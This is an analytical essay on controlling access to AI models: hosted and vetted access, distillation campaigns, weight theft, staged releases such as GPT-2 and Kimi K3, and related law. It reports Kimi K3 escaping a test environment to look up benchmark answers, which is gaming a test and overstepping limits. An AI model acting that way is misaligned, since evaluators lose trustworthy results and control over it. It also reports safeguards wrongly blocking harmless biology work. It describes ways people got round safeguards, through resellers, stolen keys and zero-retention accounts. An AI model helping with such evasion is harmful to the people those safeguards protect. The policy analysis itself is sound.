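Brundage and colleagues proposed this kind of access as a security measure in 2018, under the name central access licensing. Customers would use a capability through secure data centres without receiving the underlying code. The operator could limit how fast each customer used the system, making mass fraud slower and less profitable. It could also forbid malicious use in its terms, which would give it clear grounds for legal action.

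*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) develops the idea more fully. A file of weights is both a tool and information that people can copy and study. Developers who worry about misuse often publish some of the information and withhold the rest, but the same knowledge usually serves both good and bad uses. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it.

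Limiting misuse of a model offered without its weights takes two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, the voice-cloning company Lyrebird made people record set phrases. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls.

A hosted service can also distinguish between uses that the model itself cannot tell apart. OpenAI allowed some uses of GPT-3, such as picking keywords out of a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged social media posts case by case. It could change these rules whenever it learned of a new abuse.

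### Four forms of hosted access

| Form | What the user can do | What the developer can see and stop | What the user can learn about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain queries | Send requests and receive answers | Every request and answer; it can block, slow or ban users | How it behaves |
| Queries that return internal information | Also examine reasoning, probabilities or internal calculations | The same, and it chooses which details leave the server | Something of how it works, and better material for a copy |
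| Hosted fine-tuning | Change the model's behaviour with new examples | The examples, the changed model and its later use | How it responds to training, but not its weights |
| Wider abilities for vetted users | Do work the public can't, such as testing attacks | The same as for queries, plus who the user is | What it can do with fewer safeguards |

A provider that sees every request to its model can still miss harmful ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing game, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts, but nearly every exchange would probably have passed a filter that judged each one separately.

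Information about a model's internals helps outsiders study its safety. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send an analysis program to the developer, who would run it on the private model and return the results. In 2022, it was unclear how much detail a developer could reveal without helping someone rebuild the model. This is now a practical problem for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the reasoning helps users check the answer but is also very useful for training a rival's model. Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original.

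With hosted fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a customer's examples and keeps the resulting weights. The researchers who removed Llama 2's safeguards used their own copy of the model. On a hosted service, they would have had to send their examples to Meta, which could have rejected the examples or tested the resulting model before letting anyone use it. Checking the examples isn't always enough, since the drug-discovery software that proposed nerve agents was apparently trained on ordinary toxicity data.

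### One model on different terms

In 2026, developers began offering the same model to different people under different restrictions. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a handful of organisations in April. It considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), but it released a public version less than three months later. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, this version, Fable 5, was the same model as the restricted Mythos 5, but with limits on what users could do.

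Anthropic later repeated the arrangement with Fable 5.2, which anyone can pay to use, and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that when the safeguards flag a request, a less capable model usually answers it, by default Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. If the safeguards disrupt their work, security teams can apply to a verification programme that offers Mythos 5.2 among other models. Life scientists can apply to a separate one.

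The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly for ordinary users, at least on one test of scientific research, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. False alarms may be a bigger problem. Anthropic had to revise the biology safeguards on Fable 5 because they were blocking too much harmless work.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers for people who offer more proof that they defend computer systems. SecurityBrief US, a trade news site, describes an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version fine-tuned for defensive work with fewer restrictions. Organisations that apply must explain what they want the model for, and OpenAI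 makes their answers part of the contract. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI also gave the model to the American and British government testing institutes to evaluate.

Both companies have had to decide how to handle customers who don't want their requests stored. OpenAI may restrict some abilities when it can't see how they are used, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Anthropic keeps Fable records for 30 days by default. It plans to let customers hold the records themselves while automated monitoring runs on them, but until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with nothing retained. This leaves a gap, since Anthropic lists abuse of zero-retention accounts among the ways state-linked researchers have evaded its controls.

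Evidence on results is mostly indirect. Anthropic describes its verification programmes but doesn't say how many applicants it has approved, what flaws they have fixed or whether any of them have misused the models. Its September report covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and apart from one attempt at copying, none of the cases involved Fable or Mythos models. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable had been public for less than three months, and the report covers selected cases that Anthropic detected on its own service.

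The report's case for vetting users is stronger in biology. Anthropic designed its filters to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and they let through most of the work of two researchers who were redesigning toxins. At least one of them was looking for painkillers and antidepressants, but the same methods could produce paralysing agents. Because a filter can't detect a scientist's intentions from a technical question, Anthropic concluded that only trusted-user programmes could safely offer the most advanced biological abilities.

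Vetting also gives a company the power to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist or defender. Some participants in the workshop behind the 2018 report thought concentrated power was the greatest threat from AI, and Brundage and colleagues warned that a provider or its employees could misuse the system themselves. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. This answers the objection only if they do set them. He adds that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it.

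### False identities and borrowed accounts

Access rules depend on knowing who the user is. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but commercial resellers open accounts there with false identities and stolen payment cards, then resell the access. The developer sees only the reseller. One account in the September report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one of these customers used Claude Opus 5 to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox.

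Criminals also use other people's accounts. In one of the hacking cases, the attackers stole a company's API key, the password that lets its software use Claude, and used it for further attacks for about three weeks. An attacker who stole an approved security team's key might also get the team's wider access to the model.

An account doesn't always give an attacker much help. A researcher outside the United States used American servers and an anonymous email address to hide their location and identity while getting help from Anthropic's models with bird flu experiments. The work involved mutations associated with airborne spread. Anthropic's filters block such work on its stronger models, so all of the exchanges took place on two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

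### Copying a model from its outputs

A user who can't obtain a model's weights can still train another model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) pointed out that distillation is not inherently wrong. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academics use the technique in research. The dispute is about companies that secretly copy a competitor's model, against its terms of use.

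Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, traces the accusations to David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

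In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September report named seven companies and gave much larger totals for some of them. The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that each campaign ran throughout the period.

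| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

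The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

The number of useful training examples may be much lower than these totals, which measure effort. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, passed the answers off as those of its Kimi model, and saved at least some of them for training.

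The American government has made similar accusations. A White House memo in April described "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the FBI and two other agencies issued an advisory that named six companies. The agencies estimated that billions of tokens had been taken since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of widespread copying, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

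Most of the replies have come from the Chinese government. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the advisory's claims unfounded and credited China's progress to its own efforts. The four companies it listed did not immediately comment. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims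 against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), which quotes an industry expert who dismissed the charge against Alibaba. The expert used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind Anthropic's figures. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argues that the copying strengthens the case for those restrictions. The figures are detailed enough that large-scale copying seems likely, but they don't establish how much it improved any particular model. When American officials claimed in July that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3, researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

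Few criminals could run campaigns like these, which take thousands of accounts and the processors to train a large model. But Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all publish weights. If a developer improves a model by copying another and then publishes it, every attacker who can run the model benefits, and the original's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic also found in its research that a copy can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities from exchanges that hardly mention either subject, because it picks up general reasoning. A developer could not prevent this by blocking only hazardous answers.

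Both the 2018 report and Shevlane suggested limiting the number of queries. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. With a limit of 100 a day per account, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts. That is expensive but possible, since one reseller network in the February case ran more than 20,000 at once. Anthropic therefore tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one, and requires proof of identity when an account looks suspicious.

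Stronger safeguards seem to push copying to other models. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, then gave up and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Vetting users may therefore protect a model from copying as well as from direct misuse, but a company can copy another developer's model instead.

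### Stolen weights

An attacker who steals the weights avoids every control on the hosted model and gets the original rather than an imitation. Brundage and colleagues expected capable, well-funded attackers to use espionage against developers that withheld their code, and the same reasoning applies to weights. A thief still has to run the model, so theft mainly helps governments and other rich groups unless somebody posts the weights online. Somebody posted LLaMA's weights online in 2023, after Meta had sent them to approved researchers.

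The size of a model's weights offers some protection against theft. The weights of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 3 terabytes, which would take nearly three days to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second. A developer that limits and monitors the data leaving its servers has a chance to notice the transfer. An employee who is allowed to move such files would be harder to catch.

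### Locks on a downloaded model

Some users need to run a model on their own machine. A self-driving car, for example, can't depend on an internet connection. Several techniques are meant to give such users a working copy they can't alter or pass on, but none is yet a practical substitute for hosting a large model.

A split model runs partly on the user's computer and partly on the developer's. The user's part is useless alone, but the two parts must exchange data for every token, so the model is slower than a fully hosted one and still needs a connection. The user also sees the data passing between the parts and can use it to train a replacement for the missing part. A smaller missing part is easier to replace, and DialoGPT's users needed only a short program to do it.

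A hardware-locked model runs only on a chip that protects it. The 2018 report described hypothetical chips that would prevent anyone from copying a model without first deleting the original, which would fix the number of copies. Secure processors cost much more than ordinary ones, and according to the report, none were known to be designed for AI. Some data-centre processors have since gained a protected mode, but a developer that wanted to reach the public would need such chips in ordinary computers. Attackers would then have unlimited physical access to the chips, and any one of them who extracted the weights could share them with everyone.

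Encryption can make a model work properly only for someone with a secret key. Shevlane describes versions that also resist fine-tuning, and time-limited keys that would let a developer withdraw access. But an approved user can share the key, and an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so its owner can then copy them. Methods for computing on data while it stays encrypted would prevent this copying, but they are far too slow for large models. Even if the encryption worked perfectly, the developer could not see what people asked the model to do.

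## Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer opens access one step at a time. At each step it watches what people do with the model and gives defenders time to prepare. It then widens access, keeps it the same, or withdraws it. Withdrawal works only while the model stays on machines the developer controls, so publishing the weights has to be the last step.

Developers can stage a release in different ways. OpenAI published larger and larger versions of GPT-2. Grover's developers gave the same model, a fake-news generator, first to a few people and then to everyone. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service before it published the weights. In each case, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* explains, partial access gives the developer a chance to notice unexpected uses and change its plans before a full release.

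A short stage may end before the company notices any misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers seriously misuse a hosted model ten times a month and the company notices one case in ten, or one a month on average. If the cases come at random, the chance of noticing at least one within t months is 1 − e^(−t), which is 30% after 11 days and 95% after three months. Even a long stage gives only indirect evidence about the next one, because a larger model, or weights that people can retrain, lets them do things they couldn't do before.

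### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it in stages, publishing the full model nine months later. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says the time between releases was meant for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew larger.

| Month | Largest public version | Published at the same stage |
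|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | The research paper |
| May | 355 million weights | A collection of model outputs and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million weights | A legal agreement that other organisations could use to share models |
| November | 1.5 billion weights | Code and a better detector |

By August, four research organisations were studying both the 774-million-parameter version and the full model, which was still private. OpenAI had asked Cornell University to examine how easily generated disinformation fools people. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still work after someone fine-tunes the model.

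Early results made OpenAI more cautious. In one group of readers at Cornell, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the samples, as a propaganda team would, so the 72% partly reflects human selection. OpenAI still planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that. It didn't say how much misuse would change the plan.

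Neither happened, and OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced (2019). Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of each version's text out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. OpenAI also wanted to help people detect GPT-2's output. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule so that there would be a complete example of a staged release to learn from.

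The comparison with the previous version has the same weakness as a marginal-risk test whose baseline keeps moving. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version, but OpenAI had already released a model with 0.65 points of that gain in August. Withholding the full model in November would have held back only the remaining 0.19 points.

OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. The Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that misuse was possible. The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because text that readers believe and detectors miss could circulate without anyone reporting it. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't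 know about every threat.

Detection was the main technical defence, but it wasn't accurate enough. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and in August the company had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a website receives a million articles, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written articles but also flag 49,500 human-written ones, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 990 human-written ones.

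OpenAI concluded that detectors had to be combined with human judgment, information about a text's origin, and public education. It published its own detector to support further research, knowing that this would also help people evade it. The nine months therefore produced useful knowledge about the problem but no adequate technical defence.

### Grover and the critics

Grover appeared in May 2019, while the larger versions of GPT-2 were still private. Its developers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence published the code immediately, but for several months other researchers had to email them for the weights of the larger Grover models.

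Requiring people to request access by email gives the developer their names and lets it refuse them. This slows down people who can't train a model themselves, but not those who can use the public code, as the Brown students did when they built their copy of GPT-2. Withholding the weights could only have been a brief precaution, since the team thought malicious groups could easily build such a model.

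OpenAI's critics disagreed about what was wrong with the delay. Shevlane and Dafoe report that Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that language models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous. When his own team later published a full model without delay, he accepted that such models were dangerous and argued that this was a reason for openness, since researchers need the tools to guard against them. The Brown students thought partial publication was futile because others could rebuild the model.

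Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, approved of a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", MIT Technology Review reported. Publicity also matters for misuse, because a company creates an attention hazard when it announces that a model is too dangerous to publish.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, somebody had to create them. This is a good reason to try a staged release once, on a model that probably wasn't very dangerous. But it doesn't answer the students' objection, which applies to any model that outsiders can rebuild.

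OpenAI conceded that motivated attackers could replicate a language model even if it wasn't released. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-sized version. A group that rebuilds a model and keeps it private doesn't help attackers who can't build one themselves, and those are the attackers a delay is most likely to hold back.

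### How long a delay helps

A planned delay stops protecting anyone once attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. For attackers who can't build the system themselves:

useful delay = the shortest of (planned delay, time until someone else publishes an equivalent, time until a leak).

If the useful delay is shorter than the time defenders need to prepare, they are exposed for the rest of that time.

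OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months. The Brown students published their copy in August, after six months, and no leak is known, so the useful delay was about six months. In the last three months of the nine, OpenAI kept the model only from people who hadn't heard of the copy or couldn't use it. The useful delay was even shorter for attackers as capable as the groups that had already replicated GPT-2 privately.

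For a closed model that is good at hacking, the limit today is the time until an open-weight model catches up, which AISI estimated in July 2026 at 4 to 7 months. The table assumes that defenders start work on the day the developer announces the model.

| Case | Useful delay | Defence that takes 3 months | Defence that takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 months | Ready 3 months early | 6 months late |
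| Closed hacking model, shortest lag | 4 months | Ready 1 month early | 8 months late |
| Closed hacking model, longest lag | 7 months | Ready 4 months early | 5 months late |

A company that only has to install updates may be ready in three months. One that has to replace old equipment may need a year, and no single developer's delay will cover that. The delay still helps, since starting a 12-month defence 7 months ahead cuts the exposure from 12 months to 5. If defenders get access late, the margin shrinks, and at the shortest lag a two-month wait would more than eliminate it.

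If open-weight models catch up after 7 months, a developer that waits 12 months gains nothing from the last five. A longer wait can be useful if competitors also hold back, as some did in 2019. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large conversational model, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, explaining that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. OpenAI saw these decisions as a sign that coordination was difficult but possible. The restraint lasted a few months, until students and other developers published larger models.

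### The LLaMA leak

A leak can end a delay much sooner than a competitor can. In late February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, for noncommercial use only. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

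The useful delay was therefore about a week, and even a defence that took only three months to build would have been almost three months late. Meta could keep vetting applicants, but people it turned down could now get the model without its permission. It had also lost the chance to learn from the first group of users before deciding whether to admit more.

Restricting the files to approved users becomes less secure as more users are approved, because a single leak can make the files public. If each of n users independently has a probability p of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, that chance is about 10% with 100 users and 63% with 1,000. OpenAI shared the full GPT-2 with just four organisations before publishing it, which kept this risk low but meant few outsiders could study the model.

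Vetted access to a hosted model avoids the problem, since approved users never receive the files.

### Eleven days of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a public hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says the company was using the time to settle technical details with the businesses that would host the model and with maintainers of open-source software. Moonshot gave a reliable rollout, not safety, as its reason for the interval.

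The British and American testing institutes used the interval anyway and published their joint assessment on 23 July. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32% on flaws in the Chrome browser, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed the same attack, and UK AISI and CAISI report that the best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

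The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on the browser test alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. AISI had said it would give K3 the fuller set of tests it used for GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. Those results could help defenders but would come too late to affect the decision to publish.

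Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights on 27 July as promised (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). The download was 1.56 terabytes (TechNews, 2026, *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營*). That takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, so the release was probably irreversible by that evening.

The assessment probably could not have changed the decision. It came out four days before a date that Moonshot had already announced, and neither institute had authority over a Chinese company. Moonshot also had commercial reasons to go ahead. Within days of the launch, it had stopped taking new subscriptions because it was short of computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own processors and spread it more widely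 than Moonshot could.

The findings also supported two conclusions, depending on which models K3 was compared with. K3 was far behind the best closed models, which made its release look fairly harmless. But an attacker who wanted a private copy couldn't download those models. The best alternative the institutes had tested was GLM-5.2, which K3 had beaten on both tests. By that comparison, the release gave attackers something new, and K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the attacks. No one had announced in advance which comparison would count or what result would be bad enough to delay releasing the weights.

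At least one problem with K3 attracted attention only after its publication. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could correct this in its own service and in later models, but not in the copies people had downloaded.

Moonshot followed the same pattern with K3.1 Pro. It opened hosted access on 23 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available. AISI did not publish its finding that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 until December, about a month too late to affect the release.

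As a precaution this time, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the first stage, so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, K3.1 Pro, solved 81%. Moonshot's figure for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, was 85.7%. The removal moved K3.1 Pro from above V4.1-Flash to just below it, which fits the stated aim. But K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the new model was still much better at hacking than the one it replaced. The July assessment may have influenced this precaution, though Moonshot hasn't said so.

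Neither release gave defenders much useful delay, because eleven or twelve days is too short to prepare a defence that takes three months, let alone a year. Both hosted services were also open to the public from the first day, so attackers could start using the models when defenders did, although Moonshot could still see their requests and close their accounts.

### The comparison with software flaws

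OpenAI called the release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe trace the term "responsible disclosure" to computer security, where it means telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI used this practice to justify waiting, while Gokaslan cited its usual one-month wait to argue that OpenAI's was too long.

A delay is useful if it lasts longer than the defence takes to prepare. A month can be enough for a software flaw because the maker can often fix it in that time. With GPT-2, OpenAI's partners could measure how easily readers were fooled, but no one could send out an update that made readers harder to fool. The detector still wasn't good enough after nine months, so a one-month delay would have left defenders even less prepared. The length of a delay in one field is therefore a poor guide to the right length in another.

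The two practices also differ in who gets access at the first stage. A private report of a flaw reaches the people who can fix it and, if all goes well, nobody else, while the first stages of GPT-2 and Kimi K3 gave everyone a working model. A staged release comes closer to the software practice when defenders get the model first, or when the developer publishes defensive tools before the model. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra effort into such tools and sharing some material only among scientists. OpenAI did a little of both with its detectors and its four partners.

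The comparison fits better when the AI system's dangerous ability is finding software flaws, because the maker of each flawed program can fix it. But an ordinary report concerns one flaw, while a strong model may find hundreds in the same company's products. Suppose it finds 200 and the company can fix 20 a month, so that fixing them all takes ten months. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months, 120 flaws are still unfixed, and if it appears after seven, 60 are.

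## How laws treat each level

OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot decided for themselves how to stage their releases. Laws in the European Union, the United States and China now affect some of these decisions. The EU regulates products offered in its market, while the American and Chinese rules that matter most for model releases are export controls, which governments use to keep technology from foreign rivals.

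### The European Union's open-source exemption

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. These are models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models. Under Article 53, a provider that offers one in the EU has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on training and testing for regulators;
- give information about the model to businesses that build on it;
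- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

The open-source exemption lifts the first two obligations. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model. The training data, training code and research paper can stay private, so the law's definition of open source is close to what most people call open-weight.

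According to the Act's preamble, an open release already gives outsiders much of what the documentation would contain, but it may reveal little about the training data, so the duties on copyright and the training summary still apply.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though a provider can contest the presumption and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Publishing the weights doesn't replace this work. It lets outsiders inspect a model but doesn't establish whether the model would help a novice make a weapon. The preamble adds that compliance may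 be harder after an open release, which is a reason to involve regulators beforehand.

The threshold is a rough guide to danger. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, took:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek v3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens but used only 37 billion of its weights for each one, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Act presumes systemic risk for the Llama model but not for R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from v3 with little extra computing, even though R1 is much better at mathematics and programming.

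People who modify a model are mostly exempt from the provider's duties. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat them as providers only if they use more than about a third of the computing power that the original training took. For Llama 2-Chat 13B, that much computing power would cost roughly $165,000 at the prices used earlier for Evo 2. The researchers who removed its safeguards spent less than $200, which is under 1/800 of that amount.

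The main change in 2026 was that the Commission gained the power under the Act to fine providers of general-purpose models, starting on 2 August. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly sought to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI and did not propose changing the open-source exemption for models.

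### American policy, from monitoring to voluntary testing

In a non-binding report in July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the US government to monitor open weights instead of restricting them. It thought there was too little evidence to justify limits, and wanted agencies to collect more and be ready to act if the risks grew. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, also non-binding, called on agencies to encourage open models, partly so that start-ups and researchers wouldn't have to depend on closed providers, and left the decision to publish with the developer.

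The states passed the first binding rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign laws, found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information. It covers both open-weight and hosted models and doesn't prohibit publishing weights.

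President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government also helps choose those partners, to help defenders prepare. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or publishing models.

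The tests cover only hacking, so a model dangerous mainly for biology would not qualify. The order does not distinguish between hosted and open-weight models, although testing before release is much more valuable for open-weight models.

The administration reportedly finished the details of this arrangement in August but kept them private. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the arrangement covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours stricter rules, objected that a rulebook can't protect the public if only companies can read it (Fortune, 2026).

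### The withdrawal of two hosted models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

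The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributes the concern to a reported way around Fable's safeguards, in which a user asked the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence.

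Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day. But the episode had already affected OpenAI, which on 26 June limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a wide launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can hardly refuse such requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a liberal advocacy group, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also told Fortune that the administration was creating a de facto licensing regime.

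The legal basis for the June letter is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company privately that a particular export needs a licence. The letter covered every foreign national, but the rule it cited is about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia.

It also assumed that using a hosted model counts as an export. American law treats giving technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the technology has to be released to the person, and potential access isn't enough under the Commerce Department's guidance. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A person who uses Fable receives answers and never sees the weights or the code.

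Commerce could reply that users can copy a model by distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that computers run. A patient engineer can do that, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. The copying campaigns that Anthropic described also took millions of exchanges, so the danger of distillation is a better argument for limiting bulk use than for banning each foreign user.

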